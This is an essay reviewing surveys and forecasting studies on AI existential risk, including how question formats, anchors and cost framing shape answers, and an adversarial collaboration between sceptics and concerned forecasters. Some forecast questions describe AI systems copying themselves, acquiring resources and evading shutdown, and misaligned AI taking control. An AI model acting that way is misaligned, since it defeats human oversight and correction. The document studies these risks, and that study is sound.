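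The question also didn't say who would pay or what society would give up, so respondents had little reason not to ask for more. They did have to make a comparison in another question, about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a very capable AI system may do exactly what people tell it to and still produce a result they never wanted. More than half of the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other AI problems.

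This suggests that calling a problem important is a poor guide to what someone would give up to solve it. But Russell's problem is only one part of safety research, so this doesn't prove that support for the whole field would vanish if it meant giving something up. A survey could test that directly by asking people who want more safety research whether they would still want it if the money came from their own area.

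### Agreement on research, disagreement on speed

The researchers disagreed much more about how fast AI should advance. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
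| Much faster | 16% |

Nearly as many respondents preferred slower progress (35%) as faster progress (38%). Respondents were told that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind a rival shouldn't have put them off slowing down. But slower progress would delay any benefits AI might bring, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

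If the people who answered the two questions had similar views, at least 35% of researchers must have wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress. Some may see safety research as the way to avoid having to slow down. They could agree on more safety research with someone who wants a slowdown, but oppose that person on almost any policy that limits AI development.

More than half of the survey's respondents also said that people's concerns about AI risk come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. On the same assumption, at least about a quarter of researchers must have held that view and still wanted more safety research. They may not share the fears of others who asked for more.

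Field found a similar pattern. Most of the experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but they disagreed about when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

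The apparent gap between the professions also depends on which statement they rated. The table gives their average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

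Safety researchers and industry respondents were one point apart on whether to be concerned, and two points apart on whether others exaggerate the risk. Industry respondents disagreed slightly more strongly than safety researchers with the statement that safety work wastes time. Answers to that statement alone would not have shown that the safety researchers were more worried.

These averages are rough. Only 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was working. But the gap on whether risks are overstated is large, so a few different answers probably wouldn't erase it.

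### When experts have to choose

Some surveys make respondents prioritize by asking what worries them most. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analyses 3,718 answers from AI researchers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, which put it outside the top ten. Malicious use came first, with 11%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

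These answers don't contradict the extinction estimates, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as the greatest worry since it is already happening. If everyone considered extinction the second-greatest worry, it would receive no votes. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how much money people think should go to preventing extinction when they can divide a budget among several problems.

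The ranking also depends on how the research team grouped the answers, which respondents wrote in their own words without a list of options to influence them. Karanam lists "alignment and control" (4.0%) separately from "existential risk" (3.4%). Merging them would give up to 7.4%, enough for fourth place, although some answers may have counted in both categories. AI Impacts gives a response rate of 4% for what appears to be the same survey.

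In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, using both free ratings and a forced choice. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' answers and reasons. When rating the risks separately, the experts gave 18 of the 24 an average chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no additional measures. "Catastrophe" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than in the 2022 tournament.

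The experts could rate every risk as serious, but they then had to choose the three of the 24 that concerned them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of their lists, followed by power centralisation on 24%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

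Part of the difference may arise because the experts rated the severity of only the risks within their expertise, while everyone chose top concerns from the full list. For example, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity, perhaps because people outside a field judge its risks differently.

The experts also estimated the risks in a world where governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between AI developers. These answers indicate how tractable the experts think the risks are, which most surveys ignore, but not how much they think the efforts would cost. Saeri and colleagues gave no spending figure, such as a percentage of GDP, because they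 feared it would anchor the answers. Two experts could therefore agree that mitigation would nearly halve a risk while one imagined voluntary safety tests and the other imagined costly international inspections.

### The safety leaders who split over misaligned AI

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in the field, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

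That question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so the figures don't measure AI risk alone. Respondents also differed over what counts as disempowerment, which may explain some of the spread in their answers. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to several problems. Answers ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more":

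- **AI-enabled human takeover**, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, averaged +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more.
- **Better futures**, meaning work to improve the long-term future beyond avoiding disaster, averaged +0.51.
- **Misaligned AI takeover**, in which AI systems with goals of their own take control, averaged −0.14.

The last average combines two groups that disagreed. Respondents who expected at least an even chance of AGI (AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy) by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The overall average is too close to zero to show much of a lean either way in a group of 59, so the disagreement between the two groups is more informative.

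The split probably reflects more than the disagreement about risk. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. The organisers did not report how the answers on misaligned AI varied with risk estimates, so their results don't show whether people who put the risk at 50% wanted more for it than people who put it at 14%.

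They also did not explain why timelines mattered. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 may think misalignment is an emergency and other work can wait, while someone who expects it in 2040 may think AI companies have time to solve more of the problem themselves and the field should use those years to build up neglected areas.

The leaders' median risk estimate was five times the 5% that AI researchers typically gave, yet on average the leaders leaned slightly towards fewer resources for misaligned AI, while most AI researchers wanted more safety research. The researchers were judging what society as a whole does, and the leaders were judging how their own community, which already works on misaligned AI, divides its efforts, so the same person could consistently answer "more" to the first question and "less" to the second. People disagree on a priority question when the current level of effort lies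 between the amounts they want, which seems to be the case for the leaders on misaligned AI.

Respondents could also choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy, while technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15%. Those who didn't choose technical research may still have thought it important. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacks talent more than money, so some may have doubted that technical research could absorb much more funding.

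### Two readings of "on the current margin"

One critic of the survey argued that respondents had probably read the allocation question in two ways. Some may have assumed that total resources would grow, and so could ask for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one problem meant less for another. A respondent in the second group could answer "less" for misaligned AI without thinking that it gets too much in absolute terms.

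Respondents' comments support this criticism. One wrote that all the problems deserved much more support, so they had answered according to which seemed most neglected. Another wanted the community to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. That answer is about who should do the work, so it is weak evidence of how large the respondent thought the risk was.

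The two readings could produce the split if people with longer timelines were more likely to assume a fixed total. If each reading were as common in one timeline group as in the other, they would make the answers less clear but would be unlikely to produce the split. The organisers could check this by asking separately where an extra $100 million should go and which work should shrink if the total stayed the same.

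The same critic objected to the selection of respondents. The critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had recommended memos in which prominent community members promoted work on AI-enabled takeover. The critic argued that polling attendees afterwards would mostly amplify existing voices, and guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

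An organiser agreed that the group was selected and that some attendees had read the memos before answering, but thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and many attendees probably answered before reading the memos. Disagreements over how the field divides its resources partly prompted the survey.

Another critic argued that each school of thought has only a few real intellectual leaders, so averaging the views of everyone at a large meeting can't show what leaders think. The critic also said the event drew heavily on one cluster of organisations and too little on other groups, such as academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI. One attendee estimated that about half of the five groups the critic named were decently represented.

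Of the two main results, these objections cast more doubt on the support for work on AI-enabled takeover than on the split over misaligned AI. The memos argued for takeover work, so shared reading and selective invitations could have inflated support for it. They are less likely to explain the split, because inviting like-minded people should make them agree more. People who expect AGI only in the distant future were also unlikely to attend, so a broader group might have disagreed even more.

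## The public: risk numbers that move with the response scale, and what people would pay

Most members of the public have spent less time thinking about AI risk than the participants in the expert surveys, so the form of a question can affect their answers more. In one case, changing the format lowered the median estimate by a factor of about 600,000.

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who came largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams. The institute recruited them through Prolific, a website for online studies. The graduates first estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, researchers showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president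 (1 in 10 million). The researchers then asked them to give the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X".

| Format | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| "1 in X", after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

With the first format, the graduates' median for AI fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. With the second, it was more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' median.

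However, the median for AI changed little relative to the median for all causes, from 40% of it in the first survey to 50% in the second. A person who divides a fixed budget in proportion to risk needs only such ratios, so the new format might hardly have changed how the graduates would divide one. But it could have had an enormous effect on the size of the budget. At $10 million per expected death averted, removing a 2% risk of death is worth $200,000 to each person, and removing a risk of 1 in 30 million is worth 33 cents.

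### Anchors, and the lowest answer on offer

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

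A percentage scale may have a similar effect even when the question mentions no number. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is "extremely unlikely but possible" may write 1% or 2%. People see odds mainly for lotteries and freak accidents, where one in a million is an ordinary figure. Karger, the institute's research director, gave 80,000 Hours the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a New York Times interviewer asked her how likely AI was to cause extinction, Khan said she was optimistic and, in Karger's retelling, put the probability at perhaps 15%.

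The institute's follow-up changed two things at once, the format and the examples, so the medians can't show which of them mattered more. Four randomly chosen groups would separate the two:

| | No examples, or only common events | Rare events as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | First survey | Not tried |
| "1 in X" | Not tried | Follow-up |

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about what the missing cells would show. One expected the format to matter even with very few examples, because a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low to them and a 1-in-1,000 chance feels high. They thought people who want to convey a very small risk would therefore give much smaller probabilities when answering in odds. Another expected the examples of rare events to matter more than the format. Asking the same people a second time could also have had an effect, because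 some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. This suggests that some respondents weren't estimating a quantity. Karger said it could mean that they judge small probabilities badly, or that they were trying to convey that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers only rank the risk "as unlikely as anything here", and multiplying them by the value of a life produces a meaningless figure.

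Other polls fit this account only in part. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* describes a poll in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. In a later summary of its work on this question, Rethink Priorities reported that the most common answer was about 1%, as one would expect if many people wanted to express "very unlikely", but the median was about 15%, so half the respondents chose figures well above the bottom of the scale. That median is also more than seven times the college graduates' 2%, though both groups answered in percentages. Differences in education and question layout may each explain part of this gap.

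### Whether examples improve an estimate

The examples could have made the graduates' answers more accurate, since a person who can't tell one in a thousand from one in a million needs some guide to the scale. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, but after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, which was closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

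But Rodriguez could use lightning to judge the risk from wasps because both kill a few people every year. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI has no comparable reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but we can't learn much from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. People can therefore learn from a list of rare events what a small probability looks like, but not where AI belongs on the list.

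Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov has led an experiment to learn which formats produce the most accurate answers, using events whose frequency is known, such as lightning. In 2024, after a few hundred people had given forecasts, some formats were doing better than others. It would be hard to defend using a format that fails on these events, though one that works on them may still fail for AI.

### The charge that experts were anchored too

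In 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most experts already had a view of the risk and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic accepted this but pointed out that if the new format lowered the experts' answers only a thousandfold, their 3% would still fall to about 1 in 33,000.

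The same critic found possible anchors in the background material that participants received. The material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median in the first stage of the tournament, before they had seen anyone else's forecasts, was 6%.

The superforecasters had the same material and started at 0.5%, so the list can't explain the gap between the groups unless it influenced experts far more. It may also have kept high estimates down. One participant, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the extreme view and didn't want to exceed it.

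Copying a method can lead to much the same estimate as copying a number. Another participant thought that about an eighth of their team had borrowed the structure of an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps towards catastrophe to get about 5%. Someone with no firm opinion who gave each step 60% would get 4.7%.

There is firmer evidence that AI researchers' answers depend on the form of the question, but it concerns predicted dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI experts for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen by a given year. A consistent person would give matching answers to both. The experts' answers differed on every prediction question, so the paper averaged the two forms. Nobody knows how large the corresponding effect is on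 estimates of extinction risk.

### Eighty dollars for 2,000 birds or 200,000

Asking people what they would pay doesn't necessarily solve these problems. People handle money every day, and few have ever needed to tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. But their answers about money can be steady because they ignore the size of what they are buying, a tendency known as scope insensitivity.

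In the classic experiment, published in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil with nets so that migrating birds would not drown. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000.

| Birds saved each year | Average willingness to pay | Amount per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
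| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

Kahneman's explanation was that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and name a sum that matches their feelings about it, so the number of birds has little effect on their answer.

Economists who defend such surveys objected to the design. Michael Hanemann noted that the questionnaire had also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a respondent who paid attention to the percentages could reasonably have seen all three losses as trivial. The researchers had also interviewed people in shopping malls and let them name any sum, while defenders prefer careful interviews in which people vote for or against a programme at a stated tax. Richard Carson later listed about thirty studies in which people offered to pay more when they would get more. Exxon had paid for the bird study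 and had an interest in discrediting the method, because it faced claims for damage to wildlife after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill.

Carson's list shows that people can respond to scope, but the test only requires them to offer somewhat more for a larger benefit. Someone who offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $160 to save 200,000 would pass, despite valuing each bird in the larger group only one-fiftieth as much. A survey about AI risk would also be closer to the bird study than to the surveys that worked well, because any one programme would change the probability of extinction by an amount that most people would round to zero. Hanemann thought respondents in the bird study had read "less than 1%" the same way.

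Suppose Ruth's estimate of the AI risk is ten times Daniel's, and each offers $50 a year to halve it. By their own estimates, Ruth would be getting ten times as much risk reduction for the same price. They might offer the same amount because they have different views about the use of money, or because they habitually offer about $50 to any good cause. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by randomly offering some people a programme that halves the risk and others one that cuts it by a twentieth. If both groups offer $50, we can't infer anything about risk from the amounts.

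Jones avoided the problem by using the value of a statistical life instead of a survey. He also cites the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $85,000 of GDP per person, that is $3,400 each, or about $1.1 million per expected death if the measures had prevented all of them. This is well below the usual $10 million value of a statistical life, but no one chose the amount in advance.

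### Surveys that name a cost other than money

Recent surveys about AI safety usually ask people to give up faster progress, not money. In a national poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on America's technological competition with its rivals, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

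This is a better question than whether safety deserves more priority, because respondents had to accept a delay. But they didn't know how long it would be, so one month and ten years would both count as "more slowly". Someone who disliked AI might have seen the delay as a second benefit. The question also combined AI safety with data security, a more familiar worry than extinction.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters who mostly chose between policies after reading the strongest objection to each. They preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, and support for oversight persisted when the pollsters changed the wording. The institute campaigns for measures against extreme risks from AI. Its page on the funding site Manifund, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, lists more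 than $1.6 million in recent grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Including objections makes it less likely that respondents simply agreed with each policy, but the institute has a stake in the results and decided which objections were strongest.

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg carried out an academic study in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using a conjoint experiment. In this method, people choose between pairs of packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can calculate how much each feature affects the choice. Here the packages were proposals for regulating AI, with three features:

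- the purpose, which was either to strengthen people's safety or to strengthen innovation
- the regulator, which was either a government or the technology firms themselves
- the level, which was either national or international

Each person made nine choices, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. People generally preferred safety to innovation, public regulation to self-regulation, and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety was strongest among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. However, the study covered only AI in these three settings, and it measured how risky people thought AI was, not how probable they thought a catastrophe was.

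Adding a fourth feature, an annual tax, would turn such an experiment into a measure of willingness to pay:

willingness to pay for safety = effect of the safety feature ÷ effect of each dollar of tax

If a proposal's focus on safety made people 15 percentage points more likely to choose it, and each additional $100 in annual tax made them 5 points less likely, the focus on safety would be worth about $300 a year to them. Researchers could then compare this amount between people with high and low estimates of the risk. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals had no price, so their results show which proposals people prefer but not how much they would pay for them.

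People may support AI regulation without fearing AI much. In a 2023 American survey by Rethink Priorities, an estimated 70% of adults wanted an agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. At least 42% must therefore have wanted regulation despite worrying little. 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years. Many people seem to want oversight of AI for the same reasons they want it for food and drugs.

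### How people divide a budget when they know the odds

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths studied how ordinary people divide money among threats to humanity. The 2,072 participants had to allocate a fixed budget across several independent risks to make survival as likely as possible. The researchers supplied the chances of survival, so any error came from how participants used those chances to allocate the budget.

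The best answer to this problem is not obvious. Humanity must survive every risk, so its overall chance is the product of the separate chances. Suppose it has a 30% chance of surviving one threat and a 60% chance of surviving another, and the budget can add 40 percentage points in total:

| Division of the 40 points | Chance of surviving each threat | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% and 80% | 40% |
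| Best | 65% and 65% | 42.25% |
| All to the worse threat | 70% and 60% | 42% |

Reducing the risk from one threat by a percentage point is worth more when humanity is likely to survive the other, so most of the money should go to the more dangerous threat. Participants responded sensibly when one risk was easier to reduce than another, but they were too cautious and gave too little to the worst risks. Studies of savings and charity have found a similar tendency to split money equally. The results also suggest that people can take into account how easy a risk is to reduce if they are told, but surveys about AI rarely include that information.

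The error matters much less when risks are small. If the chances of surviving AI and pandemics are 97% and 99%, as Ruth believes, adding a percentage point to the first makes the chance of surviving both 97.02%, and adding it to the second makes it 97%. She therefore has almost no reason to favour the larger risk beyond the amount of risk each dollar removes. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of destroying humanity has a strong reason to, and should concentrate more heavily on AI than a simple comparison of risk reductions would imply. The level of risk therefore affects how to divide a fixed budget when the risks are very high.

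Outside the laboratory, people may also have reasons for not matching spending to the odds. Friedman (2014) surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 threats to life. Participants compared the threats in pairs, so they didn't have to put a number on any of them. Friedman recorded nine aspects of how they saw each threat, separately from how much priority they thought it deserved. He argues that Americans favour spending on counterterrorism over road safety because they believe that some victims deserve more protection and that government belongs in some parts of life more than in others, not because they think terrorists kill more people. By the same reasoning, two people could agree exactly about AI risk but want very different government budgets for it, because one thinks AI companies should pay and the other thinks protection from extinction is a basic duty of the state.

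### Whether worry behaves like a fixed budget

Critics often argue that attention to the risk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. They assume that people who worry more about one risk will worry less about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, and then measured their concerns.

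Brief exposure to the headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In all the experiments, people were much more concerned about present harms to begin with.

Participants rated each worry separately, so they could raise one without lowering another. But a government that gives another $100 million to research on extinction must take it from somewhere, even if its citizens are as worried about discrimination as before. The experiments also tested only a few headlines, whereas years of news coverage could crowd out other topics because newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. Research comparing the coronavirus pandemic with climate change has found mixed evidence on whether concern about one threat displaces concern about another. People supported more action on whichever threat the survey was about,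 but those who wanted action on one were also more likely to want it on the other.

If people have to choose between risks, they may give preventing extinction low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. An advocate for AI safety funding might therefore win more support by talking about children, but people who agreed to pay for protecting children might object if the money went to preventing extinction.

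### How far the public stands from the experts

The gap between the public's and the experts' risk estimates depends almost entirely on the response format. The AI experts' 3% is 1.5 times the graduates' estimate when the graduates answer in percentages, and 900,000 times their estimate of 1 in 30 million when they answer in odds. The second comparison is unfair because the experts never answered in odds, but saying that the two groups nearly agree is just as arbitrary. The 15% median from the poll of American adults is five times the experts' estimate.

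*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) avoided the worst of these problems by putting the same questions to 400 registered American voters and 120 experts who had written papers for leading machine-learning conferences. The voters thought AI risks were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and wanted slower development. But both groups preferred international oversight to control by single countries or companies.

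Questions about caution also produce similar majorities. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. In Gallup's poll of the public, 80% chose safety rules and 9% chose the less cautious option. The questions differ too much to measure a gap between the two groups. A scientist might think ordinary testing is enough for an acceptable balance, while a voter who chose safety rules might want years of delay.

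No comparable figures exist for money. None of these surveys collected both a probability of AI catastrophe and a sum of money from the same members of the public, and none used real donations to AI safety. The tournament's participants gave both probabilities and budgets, but the public survey included only some of the tournament's questions, and the published medians cover only risk.

The missing study could start from the institute's two formats, asking half of a public sample for percentages and the other half for odds with examples. Everyone would then divide $10,000 among several risks and vote on a tax for AI safety. If people base their spending on their stated probabilities, the division should differ little between the groups, but support for the tax should be far lower in the group asked for odds. If support were the same in both groups despite a 600,000-fold difference in their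 estimates, the probabilities would have had little to do with what people were willing to pay.

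## Restating the risk as concrete events and longer horizons

Researchers can restate a disagreement about AI risk without mentioning money by asking about a specific event, a less extreme harm or a later deadline. If people also disagree less on those questions, the similar budgets in the 2022 tournament may have resulted more from changing the question than from asking about money. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried all three changes, first in a small project in 2023 and later with a panel of hundreds of experts.

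### Eight weeks between two camps

Some participants in the 2022 tournament blamed its format for how few people changed their minds. In April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the size of the gap is not evidence about the field as a whole, but changes in the gap are informative.

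All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. They debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

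| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end of the project, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried concerned participant. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly credited the project's discussions.

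Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the stalemate, since each camp could list most of the other's best arguments. The sceptics thought that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned participants' point when they summarised the other side, so they may have understood it less fully than it seemed.

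### Measuring what would change someone's mind

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change people's estimates. They turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that took about an hour each. Almost all concerned events by 2030. The organisers then calculated each question's "value of information", which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a forecaster called Alice:

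1. Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%.
2. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%.
3. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.
4. She therefore has a 35% chance of moving up by 8 percentage points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3 points, which makes an average movement of 5.6 points.

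Because percentage points understate changes in very small estimates, the organisers used logarithms. If an answer changes someone's estimate from *p* to *q*, the information gained is

q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. For Alice it is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. If she could learn for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, she would expect to gain 0.217, the most any question could gain her. The question about self-copying AI is therefore worth 2.1% of the maximum, which would put it among the better questions for the concerned group.

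### What the evidence could settle by 2030

Even when the organisers picked the most informative question for each participant, its median value was only 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. Questions on some popular topics, such as whether AI will speed up American economic growth to 4% a year, had no value for the median member of either group.

The organisers also calculated how much closer the answer to each question would bring a sceptic and a concerned participant. The most helpful question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The table gives the forecasts of the pair with the median result, under the aliases Rosenberg's team assigned them.

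| | Chance of such a finding by 2030 | Catastrophe, estimate now | If testers find it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If we give the finding a 22% chance, the organisers' compromise between the two forecasts, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than now. On the organisers' logarithmic measure, the gap shrinks by 5.35%. Yael and Blake would disagree more if the finding were made. They would come closer only if 2030 arrived without it, because Yael would then worry less.

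Measured by group medians, however, the ratio between the two groups' estimates would fall from 250 to 25 after such a finding. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's median would stay at 25%. But the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, so it contributes little to the expected change.

This is partly a matter of consistency. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon put the risk at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Anyone with a very low estimate must therefore expect that evidence probably won't raise it much. Surprising evidence could still persuade them. The organisers asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together could have a much larger effect.

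Better questions may also exist. For the companion study *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, to find informative events. Eight superforecasters then rated the resulting questions. Those that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites. But the best question at any date, about AI causing many deaths while society failed to respond effectively, scored only 6.3% of the maximum.

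Each camp's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would worry much less if three of five named safety researchers halved their own estimates. Most sceptics wouldn't change their estimates at all, so the organisers expected the answer to widen the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the camps differ over what counts as good evidence, because sceptics distrust long theoretical arguments and prefer historical comparisons. Commenters pointed out that the concerned participants may rely on theoretical arguments only for AI, since anyone predicting something unprecedented has few historical examples to cite.

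### Concrete events on which the camps still disagreed

The camps gave similar forecasts for only some of the events, so describing the risk as concrete events was not enough to produce agreement.

| Event | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030 | 65% | 70% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about AI alignment accept a theoretical solution by 2030 | 5% | 5% |
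| Testers find AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |

Sceptics' and concerned participants' forecasts for extreme growth didn't overlap. The highest forecast from a sceptic was 11.2%, and the lowest from a concerned participant was 15%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Defining growth precisely made the disagreement easier to measure but didn't reduce it.

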